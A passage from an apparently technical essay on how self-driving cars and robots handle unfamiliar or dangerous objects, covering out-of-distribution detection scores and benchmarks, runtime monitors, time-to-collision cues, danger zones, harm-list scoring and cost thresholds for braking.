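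Suppose a network has two features, with variances of 4 and 1. Bags, dogs and children differ in the first feature, while the second is usually close to 0 for all of them. The average bag is at (0, 0). A new picture of a bag has features (2, 1), so its squared distance from the average bag is 4/4 + 1/1 = 2. A picture of a tumbleweed has features (2, 4), so its squared distance is 4/4 + 16/1 = 17. The average dog and the average child are further from both pictures than the average bag is.

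| | Bag | Tumbleweed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores for bag, dog and child | 9, 3, −5 | 6, 0, −8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Energy | −9.0 | −6.0 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 17 |

The softmax probability is the same for both pictures because the tumbleweed's raw scores are all exactly 3 lower, but the other two scores differ. Real networks can behave similarly. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar picture with one from a set of house-number pictures. Their softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

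Each score has its own weakness. For example, Mahalanobis distance assumes that every class forms a cloud of roughly the same shape in feature space. Real features may not fit this assumption, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. One alternative is to measure the distance to the nearest training examples, which avoids the assumption but requires storing and searching a large set of examples.

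### What the scores actually measure

The tumbleweed stood out because the network happened to have a second feature that was unusual for tumbleweeds. Li and colleagues argue that a network isn't guaranteed to have such a feature. A classifier learns features that help it tell its known classes apart, and may not learn any others.

One network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks using features that dogs share, such as fur or four legs. These examples are guesses, but the measured features of the cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

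A better distance formula would not help much here, because the features lack the necessary information. To estimate how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues devised an oracle test. They trained a linear classifier on the features of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, then tested it on images it had not seen. A real detector never has those labels in advance, so the oracle's remaining errors roughly measure what the features leave out. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a hard set of new categories.

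Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their oracle can only use straight boundaries in the feature space. A more flexible oracle might separate some inputs that theirs cannot.

Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they have no way to select the relevant features. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions that suited one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an engineer would have to know in advance what the car would encounter in order to choose them.

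Scores based on the network's outputs can flag a familiar input as unfamiliar, because they measure how unsure the model is about which known label fits. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Models are unsure about these pictures even though they come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues tried to separate them from pictures of new categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

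Networks can also be as confident about unfamiliar inputs as about familiar ones. A small network trained on cars and trucks labeled clear pictures of dogs "truck" with the same confidence as for real trucks. Larger networks were just as confident about many pictures of striped textures.

Researchers often test a detector by setting its threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measuring the percentage of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. They call this percentage FPR@95, for false positive rate, where "positive" means that the detector judged the input familiar. A high FPR@95 therefore means that the detector misses many unfamiliar inputs, not that it raises many false alarms. Random guessing gives 95%. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, maximum softmax probability averaged 66.5%.

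These scores measure something other than an input's origin, but they can still be good enough if they usually correlate with it, as they do for some kinds of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues' argument is useful because it predicts that the scores will fail on unfamiliar inputs that share the features the classifier relies on, and on familiar inputs that are ambiguous. A test that contains neither kind of input will not reveal these failures.

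### More data and examples of the unknown

If the classifier lacks the right features, one remedy is to train it on more varied data. Li and colleagues agree that this helps. Larger models with broader training learn more features, some of which distinguish unfamiliar inputs. But improvement on similar categories is slow, and the best available detector stayed well below the oracle at every size they tested. More familiar data can also hurt methods that look for gaps in what a model has learned. In one of their experiments, such a method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the model saw more familiar ones, because uncertainty about the model's parameters fell.

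Another remedy, called outlier exposure, is to show the model some unfamiliar things during training and train it to give low-confidence answers about them. When Li and colleagues tried this on a small network, detection of new categories improved on most tests. But accuracy on familiar categories fell by more than 10% under changed conditions, such as blur, fog or a different source of pictures. This would be a bad trade for a car, which encounters children in fog much more often than tumbleweeds.

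A model can also have an explicit "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognized bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters.

van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, reached a more favorable view of the "other" class. They compared five ways of training a network and five ways of scoring its outputs, OpenMax among them, on both small and large sets of categories. Outlier exposure did very well on the small sets. On the large ones, where the examples of "other" looked more like the known classes, it could do worse than ordinary training. It had taught the network to produce weak features for outliers, and the features of similar known classes became weak too.

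The explicit "other" class avoided this problem and gave the best results at every scale. On the hardest set, combining it with a newer scoring method improved results by 8.3 percentage points over plain softmax confidence.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The keyboard experiment used only two kinds of outlier, too few to teach a network much about "everything else", and van den Bergh and colleagues warn that small tests do not predict large-scale results. But in both their small and large tests, the unknown categories came from the same image collection as the training outliers. An "other" class is probably worth having in a car, but it will work best on things that resemble what its designers thought to include.

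Some researchers have tried to avoid classifiers by modeling the familiar data directly and flagging inputs to which the model assigns low probability. But how likely an input is to be unfamiliar also depends on how probable it is among unfamiliar inputs, which this method leaves out. Li and colleagues found that making a model of the familiar data less accurate could improve detection. A modern image-generating model, used to flag improbable inputs, failed badly on pictures of textures.

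*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that an algorithm trained only on familiar data cannot, in general, be sure of getting close to the best possible detector, however much of that data it has. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose some tumbleweeds look exactly like bags to the car's sensors. If half of all such shapes are tumbleweeds, the detector should perhaps reject them, but if only one in a thousand is, it should accept them. The training data contains no tumbleweeds, so it is the same in both cases, and the algorithm cannot learn from it which case applies.

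Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable when the kinds of data that can occur are restricted and the model is flexible enough. Their negative result rules out a guarantee that covers every situation, but a particular detector may still work on a particular road.

### Where detectors stand now

The most demanding recent test comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet itself. The candidates were 2,597 pictures that an earlier relabeling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 categories. Annotators examined each one using reverse image search and AI-generated descriptions, and kept only those they could confidently identify as something outside the categories. One is a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish that ImageNet had labeled an electric ray. The final set has 655 images of 522 different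 things.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight image classifiers with 21 detectors each. The best combination, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and a refined version of Mahalanobis distance, accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images as familiar at the usual threshold. A much older and smaller network accepted 80.2% with its best detector.

The same detectors do far better on other sets. The figures below are for the most accurate of the eight classifiers, again with its best detector for each set.

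| Unfamiliar images | Accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist, a nature database | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, a broad mix of photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked by hand | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, checked by hand | 18.8% |
| Vaze and colleagues' similar categories | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Some of the older sets accidentally include pictures of known categories, which makes detectors look worse than they are. The hand-checked sets largely avoid this problem.

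Fi-ImageNet-1k is designed to be unusually hard. The people who first assembled ImageNet had accepted every image in it as one of the 1,000 categories, and more than half show a close relative of the category on the original label. A detector that accepts a barb as a ray is wrong, but such mistakes don't always change what a machine should do. For example, a car that mistakes an unfamiliar breed of dog for a familiar one will still brake for it, though mistaking a wheelchair user for a pedestrian is more serious.

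These results also make detectors look better than they would be in use, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors for each set after seeing the results, and the best one varied between sets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also found that the best kind of detector varies, depending on the network and on how far the new inputs are from the old. They could predict a good shortlist from measurements of the network, without any unfamiliar data. Choosing in advance this way lost 55 to 80% less performance than always using the best single detector, though they tested it on small pictures and not on road scenes.

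The threshold also rejects too many familiar inputs for use in a car, since it accepts only 95% of them. Suppose 1 object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a car's detector performs as well as the one that accepted only 1.2% of the plants. Among 100,000 objects, it would catch about 99 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also reject nearly 5,000 familiar ones, or about 50 for every correct rejection. A car that braked at every rejection would stop too often to be practical. Requiring stronger evidence before rejecting an object would reduce these errors but let more unfamiliar objects through.

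All these tests use single photographs. A car has many frames of the same object, and often lidar and radar as well, so it may do better than these results suggest. But the car must first find the object in the scene before judging whether it is familiar, and the tests do not require this step. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors barely separate unknown objects from background, which suggests that finding the object is a serious obstacle.

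### The case for detectors

Defenders of these methods can fairly say that the methods perform worst in the least important cases. Current detectors usually flag inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, which may well include fallen cargo, an exploding firework or the view from a camera covered in mud. Premise 2 is therefore weaker for strange-looking inputs than for those that look ordinary.

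The other reply is that a detector need not be limited to what its classifier learned. Vision-language models train on huge collections of pictures with captions, so they can compare an image with any phrase. To use one as a detector, researchers give it a list of known labels and a second list of things the image might be instead. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the known labels:

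$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

Here $t_c$ is a known label, $\hat t_m$ is one of the alternatives, and $a$ is calculated by dividing the similarity between image and label by 0.01 and taking the exponential of the result. Dividing by such a small number turns small differences in similarity into large differences in the score.

Suppose a picture of a tumbleweed has a similarity of 0.30 to "bag", the only known label that comes close. If "tumbleweed" is among the alternatives, with a similarity of 0.32, the known labels get about 12% of the total and the detector rejects the picture. With the same model and picture but a different list of alternatives, in which the closest is "hedgehog" at 0.26, the known labels get 98% and the detector accepts the picture.

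Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the list of alternatives matters just as much in practice. With no alternatives, the best vision-language model accepted 71.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. With about 5,000 words from a general dictionary of concepts, it accepted 68.9%. The rate fell to 51.3% with 20 close relatives of each known category, named by a language model, and adding the dictionary words made almost no further difference. It fell to 6.0% when they supplied the true names of the unfamiliar things.

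So the model could already tell the barb from the ray but lacked the right word to compare the picture with. This is encouraging for people who want to classify first, since language models can easily write longer lists. But adding "tumbleweed" to the list changes the task from detecting an unknown object to recognizing a tumbleweed, and anything nobody thought to list remains a problem.

Broad pretraining raises a similar question about how unfamiliar the test images really are. Li and colleagues noticed that some models became much better at detecting a set of new categories with hardly any change in ordinary accuracy. Those models had trained on a larger collection that included the "new" categories. Such training is a good way to improve a product, but the improvement is weaker evidence that the product will cope with something truly new.

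Speed also matters, and Waymo's vision-language model is the slower part of its system. A detector that takes a second to identify an input may be very useful for a blocked street 200 metres ahead but of little use for a shape at 40 metres.

### What to do with a rejected input

Even a perfect detector would establish only that an input is unfamiliar, not that it is dangerous. Bendale and Boult left the question of what to do with rejected inputs mostly to whoever designs the system, but they suggested some options. A person could label the input so that the model can learn the new category, or the system could consult another kind of sensor or clean up the image and try again. In one of their examples, someone had altered a picture of a hammerhead shark so that the network classified it as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected the altered picture, but after a slight blur accepted it as a hammerhead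 with a probability of 79%.

These options take different amounts of time. Blurring an image and running the network again takes a fraction of a second, while a label from a person might not arrive until the next day. The car in the earlier example has only 1.9 seconds before it must brake.

Rejecting an input also leaves the planning software without a label from which to forecast how the object will move. The designer has to supply a substitute in advance, such as a wider range of possible movements or a lower speed. Under Chow's rejection rule, a system withholds a label when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from a rejection. Applying the rule requires someone to have already worked out the loss from a rejection, which depends on what the car does next.

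Uber's engineers had made that choice for objects labeled "other": the software assumed that they would stand still.

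## Signs of danger that do not depend on a label

A tumbleweed is unfamiliar to a model trained on bags, dogs and children, but it can hardly hurt anyone. A child running into the lane is familiar, and an emergency. Whether a thing is familiar and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, and a car can meet every combination:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A child running into the lane | A car parked in a driveway |
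| Unfamiliar | A heavy machine part lying in the lane | A tumbleweed blowing across a field |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs sorts things by row, but the planning software needs them sorted by column.

Uncertainty describes the model's answer rather than the object. A model may give "dog" and "fox" equal probabilities for an animal in the lane, even though either label calls for braking. It may also give a wrong label with high confidence. Taha and colleagues imagine a car that mistakes a heavy metal object for litter and keeps driving towards it.

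### What a monitor should predict

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model as it runs and rejects its unreliable outputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors by what they check: the operating conditions, the input's resemblance to the training data, or the model's behavior. For an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway, one monitor might check that the weather is within the designers' limits, another that the image resembles the training images, and a third that the model's outputs look normal.

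*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor's job is to catch the model's errors, whether or not the input is familiar. The paper defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model labels correctly, $D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, where $f(x)$ is the model's label and $\Omega(x)$ is the true one. The monitor should reject every input outside that set.

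The experimenters then measured how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would help. No such detector exists, but they could simulate one because they knew which pictures were unfamiliar. They used two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new categories, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because networks also mislabel some familiar pictures. It missed more when the pictures showed known categories under changed conditions, and it threw away many correct labels. One network labeled 94% of ordinary pictures correctly and 80% after the experimenters made them twice as bright. Rejecting every brightened picture would discard about four correct labels for each wrong one.

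Even these figures overstate the detector's usefulness, because unfamiliar pictures made up a large share of each test. Suppose only 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a network mislabels all of those and 6% of the familiar ones. In a million inputs, it makes 1,000 errors on unfamiliar inputs and about 60,000 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch less than 2% of the errors.

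Many of those errors would do no harm. Sinha and colleagues therefore want monitors that predict whether the whole machine will fail, which they pose as an open research problem. A delivery drone can probably overlook a distant bird of an unknown breed safely, but it may crash if it overlooks a nearby tree. At high speed, missing an obstacle in just one image can make a collision unavoidable.

Dario and colleagues describe one monitor that checks for labels that flip and objects that vanish from one moment to the next. It would have flagged many such changes in Tempe. But a flipping label is a sign that the classifier is unreliable, and an odd-looking bush well away from the road would produce the same flipping. The car needs some measure of danger to tell the bush from Herzberg.

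### Time to collision from a growing image

A camera can estimate time to collision without knowing an object's size, distance or speed. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (Jagnandan, Haile and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1976 paper by D. N. Lee on how vision controls braking.

Suppose an object of width $W$ is at distance $Z$, and the car approaches it at speed $V$. If the object is small compared with the distance, its angular size in radians is about

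$$\theta = \frac{W}{Z}$$

As the distance shrinks, the angle grows at the rate

$$\dot\theta = \frac{WV}{Z^2}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{Z}{V}$$

which is the time to collision. The width cancels out.

The pale shape from earlier is 40 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. If it is half a metre wide, then in a camera where each pixel covers a thousandth of a radian, it is 12.5 pixels wide and growing by 4.3 pixels a second. Dividing its width by its growth rate gives a time to collision of 2.9 seconds. A shape twice as wide would cover 25 pixels and grow by 8.7 pixels a second, which gives the same time.

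Noise can make the estimated time to collision unreliable. At ten pictures a second, the shape grows by less than half a pixel between pictures, so if the software's measurement of that growth is off by a fifth of a pixel, its estimate could be anywhere from 2.0 to 5.3 seconds. At 10 metres the shape grows by about 7 pixels between pictures and the same error barely changes the estimate, but by then the car can no longer stop. Averaging over several pictures reduces the noise but takes time. A camera that tips or turns also shifts the image in ways that can look like growth, so many robots use motion sensors to subtract the rotation.

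The formula gives the time until the object draws level with the camera, whether the object hits the camera or passes to one side. A robot therefore also needs an estimate of how close the object will come.

### A test on a walking robot

Jagnandan and colleagues tested the cue on recordings from a four-legged robot that walks at about 1 metre a second through forests and city streets. Their program uses a pretrained network to estimate distances from a single camera, follows distinctive points from picture to picture, and fits a speed to each point's last five positions, all without identifying anything. It ignores points more than 20 metres away and points that will pass more than 3 metres from the camera. For each remaining point it divides distance by closing speed, and it raises an alarm if any result is below 1 second. The researchers tuned it with only 74 seconds of recordings.

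They compared the alarms with the same calculation done on lidar measurements. According to the lidar, a collision was less than a second away in 482 frames. The program caught 185 of these, so its recall, the share of dangers it caught, was 0.38. It also raised 190 false alarms in 40,104 safe frames, so its precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 0.49. About half the alarms were false, even with a false-alarm rate under 0.5%, because only about 1 frame in 84 was dangerous.

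The result is better when counted by obstacle. The program raised an alarm in at least one frame for 20 of the 22 obstacles that came within a second of the robot. One alarm would be enough to start an evasive move, so later misses might not matter. But an obstacle counts as caught even if the alarm came at the very end of that last second.

The researchers do not give a frame rate. At 25 frames a second, the safe frames would last about 27 minutes and contain 7 false alarms a minute; at 10 frames a second, there would be about 3 a minute. False alarms in neighboring frames often share a cause, so a robot acting on them would probably interrupt its walk less often than that. Of the 190 false alarms, 129 came from two recordings made around a bridge, and three of the other ten recordings had none.

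Many of the misses happened because the program had not followed any point on the obstacle for five frames in a row and so had no estimate. Usually it had failed to match the points from one frame to the next. Sometimes a point's estimated position had jumped by more than 2 metres, and the program discarded the point's history and started again. Uber's software similarly discarded Herzberg's history when her label changed. Software that doesn't use labels can still have this fault if it discards old positions because a new reading looks inconsistent.

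After detecting a danger, the program chose a direction that led away from the obstacle 84% of the time. But any direction within 90 degrees of the correct one counted, so a random choice would be right about half the time. The robot did not act on any of these choices because the test used recordings.

For a car at 50 km/h, a 20-metre limit would leave less than half a second before it had to brake. But most of the errors came from estimating distance with one camera. A car with lidar can measure distance directly, as the researchers did to get their reference answers, so a poor score is only weak evidence against the cue itself.

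### Danger zones

The zone that Taha and colleagues use to separate harmful objects from harmless ones is as wide as the lane, and its length in metres is

$$L = 2v + d_{\min}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $d_{\min}$ is a minimum safe distance that applies even when the car is standing still.

At 50 km/h, with an assumed minimum distance of 5 metres, the zone is 33 metres long. The pale shape at 40 metres counts as harmless at first and as harmful half a second later, about 1.4 seconds before the car has to brake. For a stationary object, the zone works like a time-to-collision threshold of slightly more than 2 seconds.

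This rule fails at high speed because the zone grows in proportion to speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², the zone becomes shorter than the stopping distance at about 110 km/h, so on a motorway the alarm would come too late. The rule also ignores how the object is moving. A van 20 metres ahead and travelling at the car's own speed counts as harmful, while a truck 60 metres away and coming head-on at 50 km/h counts as harmless, although the car and the truck will meet in just over 2 seconds.

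Taha and colleagues used the formula to label objects in a simulator, then trained a network to find objects and predict those labels from the camera, the lidar, the speed and the steering angle. The car uses this network instead of applying the formula itself. They tested the network on streets containing 11 kinds of object that were not in its training data, including barrels, mailboxes and hay bales. They scored it by average precision, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1.

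The network scored 0.74 on familiar kinds of harmful objects in these streets and 0.71 on unfamiliar kinds. This small drop is encouraging for efforts to detect danger without categories. The network's most common mistake was to mark an object as harmful one or two frames (0.3 to 0.6 seconds) early, which would often be acceptable on a road.

The network also drew many boxes around pieces of background. Counting those boxes as errors on unfamiliar objects lowers the score for harmful objects to 0.65 and the score for harmless ones from 0.73 to 0.35. So the car would have ignored most of these false detections.

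However, the test's correct answers came from the zone formula, so a high score shows only that the network learned to find objects and judge their position. The test did not measure whether those objects could do any harm, and it counted even a shopping bag in the zone as harmful.

### Finding objects without naming them

A danger zone is useful only if the detector first draws a box around the object. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked on this step alone in *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World*. Their detector, OP3Det, is class-agnostic, meaning it tries to find every object in a scene and labels them all "object".

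The difficulty is that 3D training data covers few categories, and a detector trained on it learns to treat everything else as background. The researchers filled the gap with a model that had learned to outline things in ordinary photographs:

1. Run the outlining model on each training picture. It often outlines fragments, such as one cushion of a sofa.
2. Remove most fragments, using the 3D distances between points and a second model that recognizes whole objects.
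3. Project the remaining outlines into 3D, and add them to the boxes that human annotators drew.
4. Train a detector on all the boxes, with both the picture and the 3D measurements as input.

Removing the fragments was essential. With the raw outlines, the detector found fewer new objects than it did with no outlines at all.

In one test on indoor scenes, detectors were trained with annotators' boxes for 10 kinds of object and tested on those and 36 others. OP3Det found 93% of the familiar objects and 79% of the new kinds, while the best conventional detector found 65% of the new kinds. A box counted if its overlap with the true box was at least a quarter of the space the two covered together. This standard is lenient, because a box of the right size could be off by 60% of the object's width and still count. For a crate 2 metres wide, that is an error of 1.2 metres, enough to put it in the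 wrong lane.

The researchers trained the detector on one collection of rooms and tested it on another. It found 78% of objects when the standard was a quarter overlap, but only 37% when the standard was a half. When they swapped the two collections, the figures were 73% and 11%.

OP3Det's strong results are for furniture, and its advantage nearly disappeared outdoors. After training on cars alone, it scored 66.8% on a test with cars, pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 65.7% for the best earlier detector. Liu and colleagues point out that objects on a road are small and return few laser points, and that cars dominate this test, which leaves little room for gains on pedestrians and cyclists.

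OP3Det also shows that detectors learn from examples what counts as an object. A manhole cover is part of the road until someone removes it, and the hole left behind is not an object.

### Scoring a scene against kinds of harm

Position tells a drone nothing about whether a flat roof is on fire. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, built a system called FORTRESS that compares scenes with a list of named harms. It finds safe places for a robot to retreat to, but the scoring of danger is a separate part and works as follows:

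1. Before or during normal operation, a large language model lists ways in which the robot could come to grief in its surroundings, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature".
2. A text-embedding model turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for many descriptions of scenes that the robot has handled safely.
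3. For each harm, the system measures how far every safe description is from it, and sets a threshold that nearly all of them exceed.
4. In use, an object detector lists what is near a given spot. If the description of that spot is closer to any harm than the threshold allows, the system treats the spot as dangerous.

The distance between a description with vector $a$ and a harm with vector $b$ is $1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way. Suppose 99% of safe descriptions are more than 0.50 from "High Temperature", and the threshold is set at 0.50. A roof with smoke and flames might be at 0.35, so the drone would avoid it. This threshold wrongly flags 1% of safe scenes, so ten such thresholds, one for each of ten harms, could together wrongly flag up to 10%.

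Ganai and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one that measures only how close a description is to the word "Safe". They used invented descriptions for a boat and a road vehicle, and real observations from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes caught and the share of safe scenes accepted. Random guessing would score 0.5. Each range covers three embedding models.

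| | About ten kinds of harm | "Safe" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| Road vehicle | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.66 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.63 |

Ganai and colleagues say "Safe" failed because it is too abstract. Flames are obviously connected with high temperature, but a street of parked cars and trees has no particular connection with the word "safe", which probably appears as often in text about danger as in any other text. Safe scenes also have little in common except that nothing is wrong with them. A single reference point would have to lie close to all of them and far from every kind of danger, whereas "High Temperature" only has to lie close to fires and the like.

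No embedding model was best in all three settings, and on the real robot the worst of the three models caught only about half of the dangerous scenes. An engineer would need examples of danger from the same setting to know which model to choose, and a robot in a new place lacks those examples.

The researchers also tried asking a language model whether each scene was safe. The best of three models scored 0.83 to 0.87, but a reply took between half a second and about 3 seconds, compared with about a hundredth of a second for the embedding method. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well judge better, but they would have to be much faster to help a car 40 metres from a child.

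FORTRESS can detect danger in a combination of ordinary things. A person and a ladder are each safe to be near, but a person on a ladder is close to "Worker Injury". Because FORTRESS works from the names of objects, it can handle a scene that nobody foresaw only if it recognizes the things in it. If the object detector does not report the flames on a roof, FORTRESS treats the roof as an ordinary one.

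### Risk as a property of an action

These cues are all used to rate a thing or a place. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead rates what a robot is about to do. The experiments use a robot arm that handles household objects, and its control software proposes a short series of movements at a time.

ReAP has a detector and a predictor. The detector uses the current picture to estimate the risk that the task is failing. The predictor takes the picture and the proposed movements, forecasts what the detector's internal summary of the scene will be after those movements, and scores the forecast in the same way. An alarm sounds if either score crosses its threshold. The training data consists of successful attempts, where every moment gets a risk of 0, and failed attempts, where the risk rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went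 wrong.

Balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 both in simulation and on a real arm that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. To check that the proposed movements mattered, the researchers swapped them for movements from another attempt at the same task, and the predictor's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67. When they retrained the predictor without any movements, it scored about 0.6.

The detector scored 0.74 on the same task set without considering any movements, so most of the risk was already visible in the picture. The forecast mainly led to earlier alarms. On average, the first alarm came 45% of the way through a failed attempt without the forecast and 33% with it, counting a missed failure as 100%. The forecast added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the arm took to choose its movements.

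A car approaching the shape in the lane could similarly compare the risk of holding speed with the risk of easing off. This fits the argument for responding first, since a car can estimate that one action is riskier than another without identifying the shape. But ReAP learned from examples of failure, and the real arm's examples came from the same tasks it was tested on. A car would need records of many collisions and near misses, or a good simulator, and it would learn about the kinds of trouble they contained. Failed attempts at stacking plates are also much less serious than crashes and far easier to collect.

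### Five hard cases

A plastic bag drifting across the lane can have the same time to collision as a crouching child, so any cue that uses only position and speed, such as a danger zone, will give the same warning for both. For the bag, this is a false alarm, which does little harm if the car only slows gently.

Steam from a manhole is harder to handle, because it can fill the lane for hours and reflect enough laser light to look solid. Radar passes through steam but bounces off a van, so even without a label, a car can probably drive through something that shows up on lidar but not on radar. This rule is risky near people, who reflect radar weakly and might be standing in the steam. The car has reason to slow down in any case, because it cannot see what is behind the steam.

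An overhead sign grows in the image as a wall would, and the formula gives the time until the car passes under it. A danger zone drawn on a map of the road would also include the sign, unless the software checked its height. If the sign is 5.5 metres up and the camera is at 1.5 metres, the sign will pass 4 metres above the camera, and the walking robot's 3-metre limit would exclude it as a danger. At 100 metres, however, those 4 metres are an angle of only 2.3 degrees. If the road dips by 4 metres over that distance, the sign is straight ahead of the camera. The car must then get closer to determine whether it will pass under the sign, or use a map that shows the shape of the road.

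A check for collision courses is likely to miss a child standing still at the kerb, because the child is not yet on one. In the simulated training data of Taha and colleagues, 16,280 of 17,220 pedestrians counted as harmless only because they were outside the zone. Widening the zone would take in the child, but also every lamp post, bin and parked car on the street.

A car that slows down for a child but not for a lamp post needs some information about what the child is. It might be enough to detect that the object can move by itself. If the car's sensors tracked the child walking up to the kerb, they would provide that information without a label. If the child was already standing there when the car came round the corner, the only evidence is the child's appearance, and using appearance to judge whether something can move by itself is classification, even with only two categories.

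The burning roof is dangerous even without a collision. A depth sensor would register it as a flat, empty surface that looks like a good place to land. FORTRESS can rule out the roof if the object detector reports fire or smoke. An infrared camera could do so without a label, by measuring the heat, but only if the drone's designers had thought of heat as a danger and fitted the camera.

### Kinds of object and kinds of harm

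Each of these cues depends on its designers' decision about what counts as harm. Time to collision and danger zones treat contact as the harm, ReAP learns from whatever its trainers recorded as failures, and FORTRESS works from a list. All of them still use categories, and a critic could fairly say that they replace categories of object with categories of harm.

For collisions, a measurement works well in place of a label. An endless variety of things can turn up in a road, but most of them endanger people in the same way, by being solid and in front of a moving car. The same measurement therefore covers a mattress, a moose and something nobody has ever seen before. Similarly, Ganai and colleagues expect a limited number of abstract harms to cover most dangerous scenes of all kinds, however much the details vary.

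It is less clear that harms other than collision can be detected without a label. One language model, when asked for 50 things that could go wrong for a drone over a city, listed "Toxic Gas Leak" and "Insect Swarm", which no distance sensor would detect. It also listed "Parked Vehicle", "Billboard or Sign" and "Tall Building Nearby", which are kinds of object, so a long enough list of harms starts to become the list of labels it was supposed to replace.

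Premise 3 therefore holds for solid things in the machine's path or moving steadily into it, such as the shape at 40 metres and Herzberg walking across the road. It does not hold for a child who has yet to move, or for a harm that no one thought to measure. A car that brakes on collision cues alone would be safer around fallen cargo than near a school, where it would also need to recognize children early enough to slow down before any of them stepped out.

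## When to stop classifying and act

A car can use time to collision as a warning about the shape at 40 metres, but it also needs a way to decide how strong the warning must be before it brakes. That threshold depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how much time is left. Decision theory offers rules for weighing these factors, which quantify premises 1 and 5, that waiting uses up time and that delay does more expected harm than false alarms. Under these rules, the car should usually slow down early for anything that might be a person, as long as slowing down does little harm.

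### The cost threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the shape is dangerous, $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{miss}$ the cost of a miss. Both costs are relative to the right response, so a correct response costs nothing. If the car responds, it can only lose by a false alarm, and its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$. If it doesn't respond, it can only lose by a miss, and its expected cost is $p\,C_{miss}$. Responding is cheaper when $p\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{FA}$, which rearranges to

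$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{miss}}$$

Suppose the shape is 95% likely to be a bag and 5% likely to be a person. If braking for a bag is a loss of 1 unit and hitting a person is a loss of 1,000, the car should brake whenever the probability of a person is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake here, even though the shape is probably a bag. The expected loss is 0.95 units for braking and 50 for holding speed.

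Other costs give other answers for the same 5%:

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Better choice at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Brake |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | Brake |
| 1 | 19 | 5% | Either |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1% | Hold speed |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% | Hold speed |

The better choice changes when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The fourth row might describe a shape that is either a bag or a traffic cone. The last row might describe a hard stop with a truck close behind, where braking for a bag could cause a crash.

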